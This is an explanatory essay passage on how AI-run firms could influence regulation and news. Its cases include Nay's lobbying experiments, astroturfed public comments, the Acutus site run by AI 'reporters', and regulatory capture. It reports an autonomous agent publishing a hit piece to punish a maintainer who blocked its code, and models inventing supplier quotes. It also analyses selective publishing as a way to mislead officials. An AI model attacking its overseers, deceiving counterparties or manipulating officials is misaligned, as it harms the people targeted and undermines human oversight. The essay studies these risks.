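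In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer, Shambaugh, traced what had happened. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through a user's accounts. Its anonymous operator later came forward and said its instructions were to fix bugs in scientific software and blog often about the work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online.

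A file that defined the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an "asshole". The file contained nothing about attacking critics. The agent may have written some of the instructions itself, since OpenClaw lets agents edit the file.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He found from the activity log that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This gives his view some support but doesn't rule out a message from the operator. 404 Media was more sceptical and warned that people often exaggerate the independence of such agents.

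About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its attack and not to his account or the original discussion. This is his own estimate, and he was a party to the dispute. Still, it fits the well example, since readers judged the statement in front of them and few had time to check the facts. The post contained plain factual errors, and the maintainers later concluded that the change would not have been worth making anyway.

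Shambaugh called the attack an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". For the production web, the more important part is that the target was a gatekeeper. A maintainer who decides which code enters a popular library is a minor overseer, and the agent tried to penalize him for refusing its code. An AI-run firm could do the same to an inspector simply because the inspector was blocking a sale, even if the firm had no general wish for good publicity.

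Publishers are more careful when they have a reputation to lose. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as the system working, because readers knew whom to blame, whereas nobody could trace the agent to anyone. An AI-run firm has a brand and customers, so it would have reason to be more careful than Rathbun when publishing under its own name, but also reason to publish its attacks under a different name.

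### Owners, goals and retractions

Humans still own all these businesses and are legally responsible for them. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the two workers at Andon Market and guarantees their pay. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, requires directors to be natural persons. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The corporation's contracts and payments would have legal effect only if they carried a digital certificate traceable to the owners. That should work for a loan, but a press statement can persuade people without a certificate, so an agent that wanted to publish anonymously could leave it off.

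Humans also set the goals. Anthropic told Claudius to make money and rewrote its instructions when it gave too much away. Anthropic did not train a model to be a shopkeeper, so the feedback came mainly through people, who read the results and changed the prompts and tools. Apart from any notes a model keeps, none of these experiments has the automatic loop in which approval shapes what the software does next. The real shops also lack competition. An Andon Market employee told Axios that the staff were "not pushing sales" and just wanted to see what went right or wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

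Owners can also take back what their software publishes. Anthropic's staff removed Mihir as chief executive, and Claudius could never buy anything without checking with a human first. Rathbun's operator could have deleted the blog post within minutes. But the agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the post stayed online even after the agent had published an apology. The operator had stopped supervising closely to see what the agent would do by itself, and said they had responded to its reports of angry comments only by telling it to "act more professional".

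## Lobbying run by AI

A company that wants to change a rule has to track bills and proposed regulations, judge which of them affect it, write letters, suggest amendments, choose whom to approach, and persuade officials that the public agrees. If all that fails, it can threaten to leave. People still do most of this work, with growing help from software. The companies in Critch's scenario hardly lobby, so the evidence on how much of the work AI could take over comes from researchers' tests and from campaigns by ordinary firms.

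### Finding the bills that matter

Software can collect bills and draft rules on the day legislatures and agencies publish them. Deciding which ones matter to a particular company is harder, because it takes some understanding of both the law and the business. Nay (2023) used a language model for this task in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*.

Nay, a legal informatics researcher at Stanford, gave the model 485 pairs, each made up of a bill in the US Congress and a company. The prompt for each pair contained the bill's title, subjects and summary, and the company's description of its business from its annual report. The model had to determine whether the bill could affect the company, explain its reasoning and rate its confidence.

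Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company they were paired with, so always answering "no" would have been right 70.9% of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then two months old, was right 75.1% of the time, a difference of only 20 correct answers. The previous version was right 52.2% of the time. The newer model was also overconfident, as it rated its confidence above 90 out of 100 for 433 of the pairings but was right on 79% of them.

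That result would have been of little value to a lobbyist. Nay was more interested in the improvement between two successive versions of the model, which he expected to continue. Developers have since released several generations of far more capable models, so his scores are now mostly out of date. He also gave the model very little to read. An AI-run firm could supply the full text of every bill and all its internal accounts, and Nay expected richer data of that kind to make the model much more accurate.

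### Writing letters and choosing the recipient

It is not always obvious what a company should want from a bill that affects it. When the model judged a bill relevant to a company, Nay had it write to the bill's sponsor and ask for changes that would help the company. It wrote one of these letters for Alkermes, which makes drugs for addiction and schizophrenia. The bill would have made Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices. The model supported the bill on Alkermes's behalf and even praised the bill's plan to license competitors if negotiations failed.

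Nay then expanded the instructions. He reminded the model that the company disliked regulation and wanted to maximise its profits, and told it to give broader reasons for changes meant to benefit the company. The second letter still endorsed the bill, but asked the negotiators to take account of what a drug costs to research, manufacture and market, which would tend to raise the price.

In 2023, a person had to supply both the self-interest and the pretence. An AI-run firm might not need a person for either, because its software would already be pursuing profit, and later models that ran simulated vending machines made up suppliers' quotes to get a better deal.

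The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators take AI-written messages seriously. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote the rest.

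Kreps and Kriner wrote for Brookings that they used replies as a measure of credibility, assuming that a busy legislator would not answer a clearly robotic message. AI-written and human-written emails had virtually identical response rates on gun control and health policy. The AI emails did slightly better on education, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that legislators found the AI text almost as credible as the human text.

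A reply may be a form letter from an assistant, and it shows only that the office believed the sender was a constituent, not that anyone's vote changed. Some legislators told the researchers afterwards that they look for missing local detail, and a few represent districts so small that they can recognise a fake by the sender's name. These checks would be weaker against a company that has its customers' names, streets and complaints.

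Choosing the recipient takes more judgement. Nay's program always wrote to the sponsor, who is likely the person most attached to the bill as written. A good lobbyist would look for a wavering committee member instead. Software could help by ranking members by their votes, donors and local industries, which are largely public.

Personal access to legislators is harder to automate than letter-writing because it depends on meetings and past favours. But an AI-run firm could hire people who have that access. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, already hires shop staff, and a richer system could presumably hire a former legislator's aide in much the same way. Software could therefore control the lobbying while people still held all the conversations.

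### Manufacturing public support

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and accept public comments before adopting it. This gives companies a reason to astroturf, which means presenting paid or automated advocacy as the spontaneous view of ordinary citizens. Astroturfing worked on an enormous scale before capable language models existed.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing down websites or charging more for faster access. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Tali Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

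Broadband companies had funded a campaign in favour of repeal. According to the Attorney General's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), the industry hired marketing firms known as lead generators to attract people with gift cards and prize draws and sign them up. Nearly all of these firms made up the responses instead. The $4.2 million campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each.

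The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). It also found fake comments on both sides of the dispute. About 7.7 million of them apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The lead generators are a useful precedent for the production web. The companies paid for a result, and contractors found that fabrication was the cheapest way to deliver it, so nobody at the top needed to order a fraud. An AI-run firm that paid another AI-run firm per supportive comment would create the same incentive, and there might be no employee who could tell an investigator what had happened.

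A more recent case probably involved AI, though nobody has established exactly how. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for some 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. Staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

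A California air regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules, compared with the handful an agenda item usually attracts. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, uses public records to trace them to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it.

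The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the apparent senders. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. That is alarming, but five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were fake, and the agency drew no firm conclusion.

CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, a 4% response rate would account for every message without any fabrication. CiviClick offers AI tools that help people write individual letters instead of form letters. The company did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Planning Magazine is more cautious than the headline, saying only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails.

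It is also hard to know what difference the emails made. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink's side also had the support of nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and many people at the meeting objected to the cost. The margin was two votes, so any of these might have decided the outcome. Environmental and health advocates have asked state and local officials to investigate, according to Canary Media.

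Compared with 2017, AI mostly makes the letters more varied. An agency can easily group a million copies of one letter and count them as a single campaign, but 20,000 different letters look like they came from 20,000 different people. Each comment still needs a person's name, used with or without their knowledge, and an AI-run firm with millions of contented customers might get plenty of names given willingly just by asking.

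### Pressure that needs no lobbyist

Suppose software decides where a company will build its next factory by comparing taxes, electricity prices and the cost of obeying local rules. A country then passes a law requiring a person to approve major decisions, so the software chooses somewhere else. Officials see investment fall, work out why and relax the law, although nobody has contacted them and the software may contain no information about the country's politics.

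In Critch's version 1c, governments come under pressure as firms quietly move abroad, while in the AI Safety Atlas adaptation the firms announce their plans to leave. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists "economic coercion of government" among the ways industry captures regulation, but only where a company makes an explicit threat. It classifies a quiet move to a country with weaker rules as eluding the law. Both can have the same effect on legislators, but only a threat gives a reporter or an ethics committee something to look for.

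Critch and Russell see the same problem with privacy law. Europe and California have binding rules, but they warn that unless other places adopt them, such rules may only determine "where harmful algorithms operate". Birhane and colleagues report that German officials have already discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies.

A company's threat to leave a country is credible when moving costs less than staying. If a rule costs the company $10 million a year and moving would cost $60 million, leaving pays off only after six years, so a government can reasonably doubt the threat. A firm without human staff has no severance to pay and nobody to recruit in the new country. If that cut the cost of moving to $5 million, the firm would recover the money in six months.

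But automation also weakens the threat to relocate, because moving a factory that employs nobody eliminates no jobs. The government would lose taxes and perhaps some cheap goods. Mines and farmland cannot move, and a country with many customers can apply its rules to anything sold there, wherever the seller is based. The threat should therefore work best against small countries competing for industries that can easily move, and worst against a large market or a group of countries that act together, which the countries in the AI Safety Atlas story fail to do.

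### Oil, tobacco and regulatory capture

Critch and Russell support their comparison between AI companies and the oil and tobacco industries with research on regulatory capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter admits in ProMarket that capture is hard to define precisely, because it depends on what counts as the public interest. He suggests looking at the laws that legislators have passed and courts have upheld.

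The works they cite for oil are more cautious than the comparison suggests. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the economic theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities such as electricity and water companies. It covers several methods that an AI-run firm might use, including coercive pressure, jobs for former officials and the selective supply of information.

The other work is a 2013 book that Carpenter and Moss edited. Its conclusion, Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, distinguishes between strong and weak capture. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the value that industry influence destroys, and *η* the smallest net benefit that would justify the regulation. The regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is strong if the regulation is then no longer worth having, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and weak otherwise.

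For example, suppose an inspection rule has benefits of $100 million and costs of $40 million, and *η* is zero. If lobbying reduces the rule's value by $30 million, the public still gains $30 million and the capture is weak. If lobbying reduces it by $70 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off without the rule, so the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter think that strong capture is quite rare and that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst.

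A chapter of their book by Christopher Carrigan complicates the oil example. It concerns the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Carrigan finds that the industry did influence the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, whose aims may have been incompatible. Oil is hard to regulate partly because people like cheap fuel. The production web would have the same advantage on a larger scale because it supplies almost everything cheaply, so the scenario depends less on lobbying.

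Tobacco fits the comparison better. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) examines a 2012 treaty against cigarette smuggling. The treaty requires countries to put a traceable mark on every packet and forbids them to delegate the tracking to the tobacco industry, because the companies had a history of involvement in smuggling. Industry products still made up around two-thirds of the illicit market.

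Philip Morris International adapted its own marking system, Codentify, for this purpose and licensed it for free to its three main competitors. The four companies promoted it to governments through front groups and supposedly independent firms. Philip Morris then sold some of the rights to Codentify and kept others, which made the system look more independent than it was. The industry also paid for conferences, research and police training, and Philip Morris gave Interpol €15 million.

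According to later University of Bath research on the negotiations, British American Tobacco obtained drafts of the treaty before they became public and paid at least one government delegate to support its position.

Here, competing companies tried to supply the system that would monitor them. Rivals have few good reasons to cooperate, but lobbying is one of them, because a weaker rule helps them all. Each is also tempted to let the others pay for it. Four tobacco companies were able to overcome that problem, partly because Philip Morris gave its system away. The production web might contain thousands of firms, and Critch does not assume that they share a plan. Still, the price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations suggests that AI-run competitors might be able to cooperate on lobbying.

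Some people think the risk of regulatory capture is a reason to hesitate before regulating AI at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because innovation is rapid, few officials have technical knowledge, and a few companies are very rich, so hasty laws may end up protecting the industry. The argument has some force, but if the AI-run firms of the production web would be better at capturing regulators than today's firms are, it is better to write the rules while human executives are still doing the lobbying.

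### The AI industry's own lobbying

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics, but people make the decisions. The best-documented example is Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports rapid AI development and lighter regulation. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates.

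Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reported from the group's filing with the Federal Election Commission. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. Leading the Future's filing (2026) records another $25 million from January to March. All of that came from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

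Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that the super PAC gave $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, in the second quarter and still had $31.5 million for the midterm elections. Building the Future, a newer group, had spent $2.51 million supporting a single Republican candidate by 1 December, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

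In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, but the independent tracker Citation Needed counted $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent in public filings that run into the autumn. The difference may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated advocacy group that does not have to name its donors. That group organises "grassroots" campaigns against stricter regulation.

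AI companies also influence policy in ways less visible than election spending. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues legislators consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and seven mentioned the media.

Birhane and colleagues looked for such methods in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and counted 249 instances. Two people labelled each article separately. Their choices matched exactly for only 21 of the 100, and they settled the rest through discussion. The researchers had already collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture, and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the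 first group but only 3% of the second. Much lobbying probably never reaches the news.

Some of the mechanisms are also debatable. An official who repeats the industry's claim that rules slow innovation counts as an instance of one, even if she has thought about it and agrees. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure whether any of this changed a law.

None of the 27 mechanisms involves software that lobbies on its own account, and neither does Leading the Future. Its donors are people who expect to profit from AI, its staff choose which candidates to support, and the companies that stand to benefit have human executives whom a court could question. These people's interests may differ from the public's, but they need air and drinking water. The production web's companies do not, which makes their ordinary self-interest a threat to human survival.

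Even so, human lobbying could help bring the scenario about. In the third step of Critch and Russell's summary, people fail to agree on when to slow the technology down, and a network that funds candidates who oppose strict rules makes agreement harder. The network has not obviously succeeded. Axios found in July that no candidates were definitively winning or losing on AI alone, and the public backlash against AI adds pressure for stricter rules.

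### Does disclosure law cover software?

Nay leaves open how legislators should amend lobbying disclosure law once AI does part of the lobbying. He thinks AI should stop short of making law, because laws record what people value. AI developers could use them to teach machines how to behave, but that would stop working if machines had helped to write the laws. He worries less about a scheming system than about many uncoordinated letters slowly moving policy away from what citizens want.

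The main American lobbying statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company that lobbies for itself has to register only if it employs a lobbyist. "Individual" almost certainly means a human being. A federal appeals court read the word that way in patent law when someone tried to name an AI as an inventor.

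On that reading, a firm whose software writes to Congress every day might employ no lobbyist and have nothing to register. The one-fifth test creates a further gap. If software does the research and drafting, the lawyer who signs the letters may spend only an hour a week on them and fall below the threshold, so the company would disclose less even as it lobbied more.

The gap is wider for public campaigns. The Act does not count written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts, and it does not require companies to report what they spend urging citizens to write in. It would therefore not have exposed the broadband industry's comment campaign. It also does not cover lobbying of regional bodies such as the Southern California air agency. A California law in force since 2019 requires automated accounts to identify themselves when they try to influence people on political or commercial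 matters. It does not mention AI, and it probably would not cover an email that software wrote and a real person agreed to send.

Legislators could close part of the gap by requiring companies to report every contact with an official, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Officials could also ask for proof of who is behind a letter, such as the digital certificate that the proposal for algorithmic corporations would require for contracts. A regulator could refuse to consider any submission without one. This would hurt citizens who have good reasons to hide their names, such as an employee who wants to report her own company.

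## News produced by AI-run firms

A company that fails to persuade an official by writing to her can try to change what she and her voters read, as the DAOs do in version 1d. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* does not describe how the DAOs run their news sites, but software can already do most of the work of running one. In April 2026 an investigator found a site that appeared to automate nearly all the steps.

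### From a topic to a chatbot's answer

An AI-run cement company might want builders to stop buying from a rival. Its software already reads inspection reports, court filings and price lists, so it can pick as its topic the fact that would help the company most if builders knew it. If the rival's main kiln has failed a safety inspection, the software collects the inspector's report, the record of past accidents and a few earlier news stories.

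Current software makes mistakes when it writes news. Civic Sunlight, which produces AI-written newsletters about local government, told readers in Concord, New Hampshire, that the city council had approved money for two projects. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the council had only discussed the first and had funded the second years before. The company puts its accuracy at about 90 to 95%. If that means 5 to 10% of items are wrong, a ten-item newsletter would contain at least one error about 40% to 65% of the time. A firm that hoped to win trust with true stories would need to be much more accurate.

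Quotations make a story look as if a reporter worked on it. The cement company's software can email questions to a safety engineer and paste her answers into the story. Because she can't see or hear who is asking, she may not realize that there is no reporter. The company can also frame the issue through its questions and leave out any answer it dislikes.

Drafting is probably the easiest step. The top editor of Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* said his newsroom uses "AI rewrite specialists" to take over nearly all the writing for some reporters, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A second model can then check the draft for style, sources and invented quotations. But it would pass an accurate story that left out the cement company's failed inspections, unless someone had told it to look for omissions.

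Once a firm has built this process, another outlet costs very little. Patch, an American network of local news sites, uses AI to write morning newsletters from human-vetted websites and readers' submissions. A Patch product manager told GBH for *Local Gannett-owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025) that the network had grown from 1,200 communities to more than 7,000 within months without hiring anyone. Many of those communities get only AI-generated content from Patch. The cement company could run a site for every town where it sells cement, and let other publishers copy the stories for free.

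The last step is to reach people who never visit the site. Many people now ask chatbots about the news, which search the web and summarise what they find. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* describes a German test that put 675 queries to five AI systems. ChatGPT and Perplexity mostly used journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's search summaries relied more on government and civil society sources. Claude also cited the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, several times. A few citations in one country are weak evidence, but they suggest how an obscure site could reach a large audience. Readers of a chatbot's summary may never see the site's home page, which might have made them suspicious.

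### Why true stories can mislead

True leaks like those in version 1d can mislead. For example, a builder might want to know whether the rival cement supplier is in trouble, and start out thinking it equally likely that the supplier is failing or sound. In this hypothetical case, 70% of the news about a failing supplier is bad, compared with 30% for a sound one. The builder then reads three bad stories on a site she takes for an ordinary newspaper that prints whatever its reporters come across.

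Three bad stories in a row have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, if the supplier is failing, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, if it is sound. They are therefore about 13 times as likely if the supplier is failing, and the builder should now be 93% sure that it is.

But if the AI-run company owns the site, it may know a hundred facts about its rival and publish only the bad ones. Around thirty of those facts would be bad even if the rival were sound, so the site could have run three bad stories whether or not it was, and they give the builder no reason to change her estimate from 50%. The same true stories could appear whoever owns the site, but the rule for choosing them would differ, and she cannot guess that rule without knowing the owner.

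The owner also chooses when a story runs. If a story about the kiln appears a week before builders renew their contracts, the rival has no time to repair the kiln or explain.

People already use similar methods in politics. News From The States examined the Alaska Navigator, a website that looks like a local news outlet but belongs to the political group One Nation and praises Senator Dan Sullivan. News From The States pointed out that Sullivan was not an original sponsor of one bill and had signed on only about a week before it passed the Senate. A reader who confirmed that he had co-sponsored the bill could still get the wrong idea of his role.

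Selective news can also help its readers. If the kiln is dangerous, the builder is better off knowing, whoever tells her. An anonymous site with nothing new to report has to compete with all her other sources. The sites in 1d have secrets to reveal, but most AI-written sites today rework material already online.

### A reporter called Michael Chen

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, who wanted his comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email included a finished title for the article, which Chen had supposedly not written yet. It offered only a written interview and came from a general address for reporters at The Wire by Acutus. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies.

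*The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026), an article in the Midas Project's publication Model Republic, examines the news site Acutus. The site went online on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles by the time of Johnston's analysis, on subjects from pharmacy reform to nuclear energy. It advertised "independent reporting" but named no editors, reporters or owner. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Pangram rated 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human work.

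The site's code was better evidence than the detector's result. The site sent parts of its private editing interface to every visitor's browser, where Johnston could read them. They included a form for starting an article, with a box for background information for the AI to use "when generating questions and writing the story". A button marked "Generate Story Draft" produced the text, and another let a dissatisfied user regenerate it.

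A public web address also returned the site's entire database, including a record of how each article was produced. AI reviewed the articles under headings such as quote accuracy, source verification and fact-checking. It flagged problems and proposed corrections, and someone, presumably a human user, then marked each problem as resolved. The median time was 44 seconds from the first resolution to the last, and 10 seconds from the last resolution to publication. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles while the AI reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

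Those 44 seconds cover only the time spent on corrections, so someone could have read the whole article beforehand. But a careful reader would probably not have published 42 articles that the reviewer still rated as unfinished.

Johnston concluded that Michael Chen was an AI agent. The code refers to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", and a message in the interface states that interviews submitted by the agent will appear there for review. Searches found no reporter of that name at Acutus, and Pangram rated the email as fully AI-generated. The evidence is strong, though the code does not show who or what sent any particular message.

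At least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, answered. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of "a number of independent journalists". The article, about hiring people for their skills, appeared eight days before a bill on that subject went to the floor of the House of Representatives. The timing may be a coincidence, but a selective publisher would choose the same timing.

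The site also put pressure on AI safety advocates. One article criticised John Sherman for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. It listed the clients of his separate video business and reported that Acutus had asked them whether they would keep working with him. None agreed to comment, though one had supposedly "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. Such a question can lose someone a client even if nobody reads the article. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a similar approach in February, when "Chen" asked the campaign group to respond to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

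Acutus appeared to want AI systems to read its stories too. It gave specific AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, generous permission to copy its pages, and it offered its stories as a free wire service under an open licence. In a file meant for language models, it described itself as independent journalism and promised a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". That was an odd promise for a newsroom of human reporters, since "hallucination" in this sense usually refers to errors made by AI.

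### Who ran Acutus, and who paid

The code does not identify the people who filled in the forms, so Johnston traced them by other means, which leave more room for error. He found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire, had posted or reposted two of them. Many of the site's articles dealt with politics in New Hampshire and Maine. One quoted Hynes praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy, which suited a home builders' association that was a Novus client. The article did not mention any connection between Hynes and the site.

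Another clue came from the site's own records. Ten days before President Trump signed a law to rein in pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage prescription drug plans, Acutus ran an article attacking them. Its internal list of sources included statements from PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, although the article quoted nobody from the group. PhRMA had lobbied for the law and is a Novus client. Any writer on the subject might have consulted PhRMA, but together with Hynes's posts, this evidence makes Novus a plausible operator of the site.

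The link to the AI industry is less direct. Novus also lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Targeted Victory's co-founder Zac Moffatt runs Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, with Josh Vlasto. Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using Acutus to spread its views. But a client list does not show what a client paid for. Only about 15% of the articles, or roughly 14, dealt with AI, and the rest could have served Novus's other clients. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising".

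According to the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future responded in a post that it had not known of Acutus, that a vendor had apparently "used it without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with that vendor. So someone working for the super PAC probably did use Acutus. The post did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for. Whether Leading the Future's money paid for any of the articles remains unproven.

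An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with the super PAC Leading the Future or its sister organisation, Build American AI, and had given them no funding or other support. OpenAI added in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It also called on groups that campaign on AI not to astroturf. The statement does not mention Acutus.

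Later reports complicated both denials. In June the head of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, according to Obsolete, and OpenAI again denied being one. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz also linked Build American AI to two X accounts that posed as opponents of each other. One ridiculed people who worry about AI, and the other pretended to be someone worried about AI and used violent language. Neither report adds information about who ran the news site.

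Acutus published nothing after the investigation but was still online in August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The article describes the site as a dismal failure, with almost no traffic even before Johnston exposed it. It considers AI-made images and videos on social media a much more effective way to influence people.

However, attracting readers may not have been the main purpose. A lobbyist could send a legislator's aide one favourable article that looked independent, and Fuller's name would have helped. Nobody has shown that this happened.

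People also directed the whole operation at Acutus. Someone chose the topics, supplied the background and probably some of the anonymous quotations, and pressed the button to publish, but few other jobs remained for people. In an AI-run firm, the software that already follows bills and complaints could also choose the topics, and an automatic rule could replace a person who takes ten seconds to publish, though giving people a reason to read the site would be harder.

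### How much of the news AI already writes

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, announced in March that it had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms", websites that publish large numbers of AI-written and often inaccurate articles. NewsGuard lists a site only if it has clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of the content and strong evidence that people barely supervise it, so a newspaper that uses AI under proper editing does not count.

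The Decoder reported in March that the number of content farms on NewsGuard's list had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. By early August, Plagiarism Today put the number at more than 3,700, up from 277 in June 2023. Growth at the March rate would have taken it past 4,300, so either the farms were multiplying more slowly or NewsGuard's list was lagging behind them.

Most of these sites are poor models for version 1d. Many exist to collect advertising money, often from well-known brands that do not know where their advertisements appear. These sites need clicks, whatever their readers believe, but they may still do harm. Researchers who study "pink slime", low-quality sites that imitate local news, found AI-made articles that quoted a fictitious "Dr. Emily Bell" as an expert. In Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime*,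 they said they had no reason to think the sites drew much traffic, but worried about what would happen if one such article spread.

A small site can spread its stories when a more trusted writer repeats them. *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, a blog post, relayed a report that a company had bought local papers in Alabama, replaced their journalists with AI and gone under. The blogger later added a correction saying that the report seemed to be false, that some of the supposedly dead newspapers still appeared to exist, and that the site that published the report looked like an AI-generated newsroom. A reader had alerted him after he sent the story to his subscribers.

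AI-written text reaches many more people through established newspapers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the computer scientist Jenna Russell and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It rated about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers, on subjects such as weather and technology, and within certain ownership groups. Opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers. Russell and colleagues checked 100 flagged articles by hand, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

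The study of newspapers, the investigation of Acutus and NewsGuard's new detection service all rely on Pangram, whose founders are among Russell's co-authors. If the detector is biased, all three results are biased in the same direction. Johnston could also check the Acutus findings against the code, but the newspaper study mostly lacks a separate check.

Flagging an article also doesn't show that software chose the subject or decided to publish it. *The Plain Dealer* still has an editor whom readers can complain to, and a columnist who asked a chatbot to tidy her argument still holds the opinion. But when newspapers use AI to write routine articles such as weather reports, it is harder to pick out an anonymous site like Acutus by its prose. If both read like a chatbot, readers have to judge them by something else, such as who is responsible for them.

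The same trend might weaken newspapers as a check on AI-run firms. A newsroom that saves time on routine stories could spend it on reporting that software cannot do, or it could dismiss the reporters. Patch used the technology to cover towns it had never served, so it did not replace any reporters. For the production web, it matters most whether newspapers still have reporters to visit the factories.

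### Europe's labelling duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the "deployer", the person or organisation using an AI system, to disclose when the system has generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and a July amendment that delayed other parts of the Act did not delay it. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

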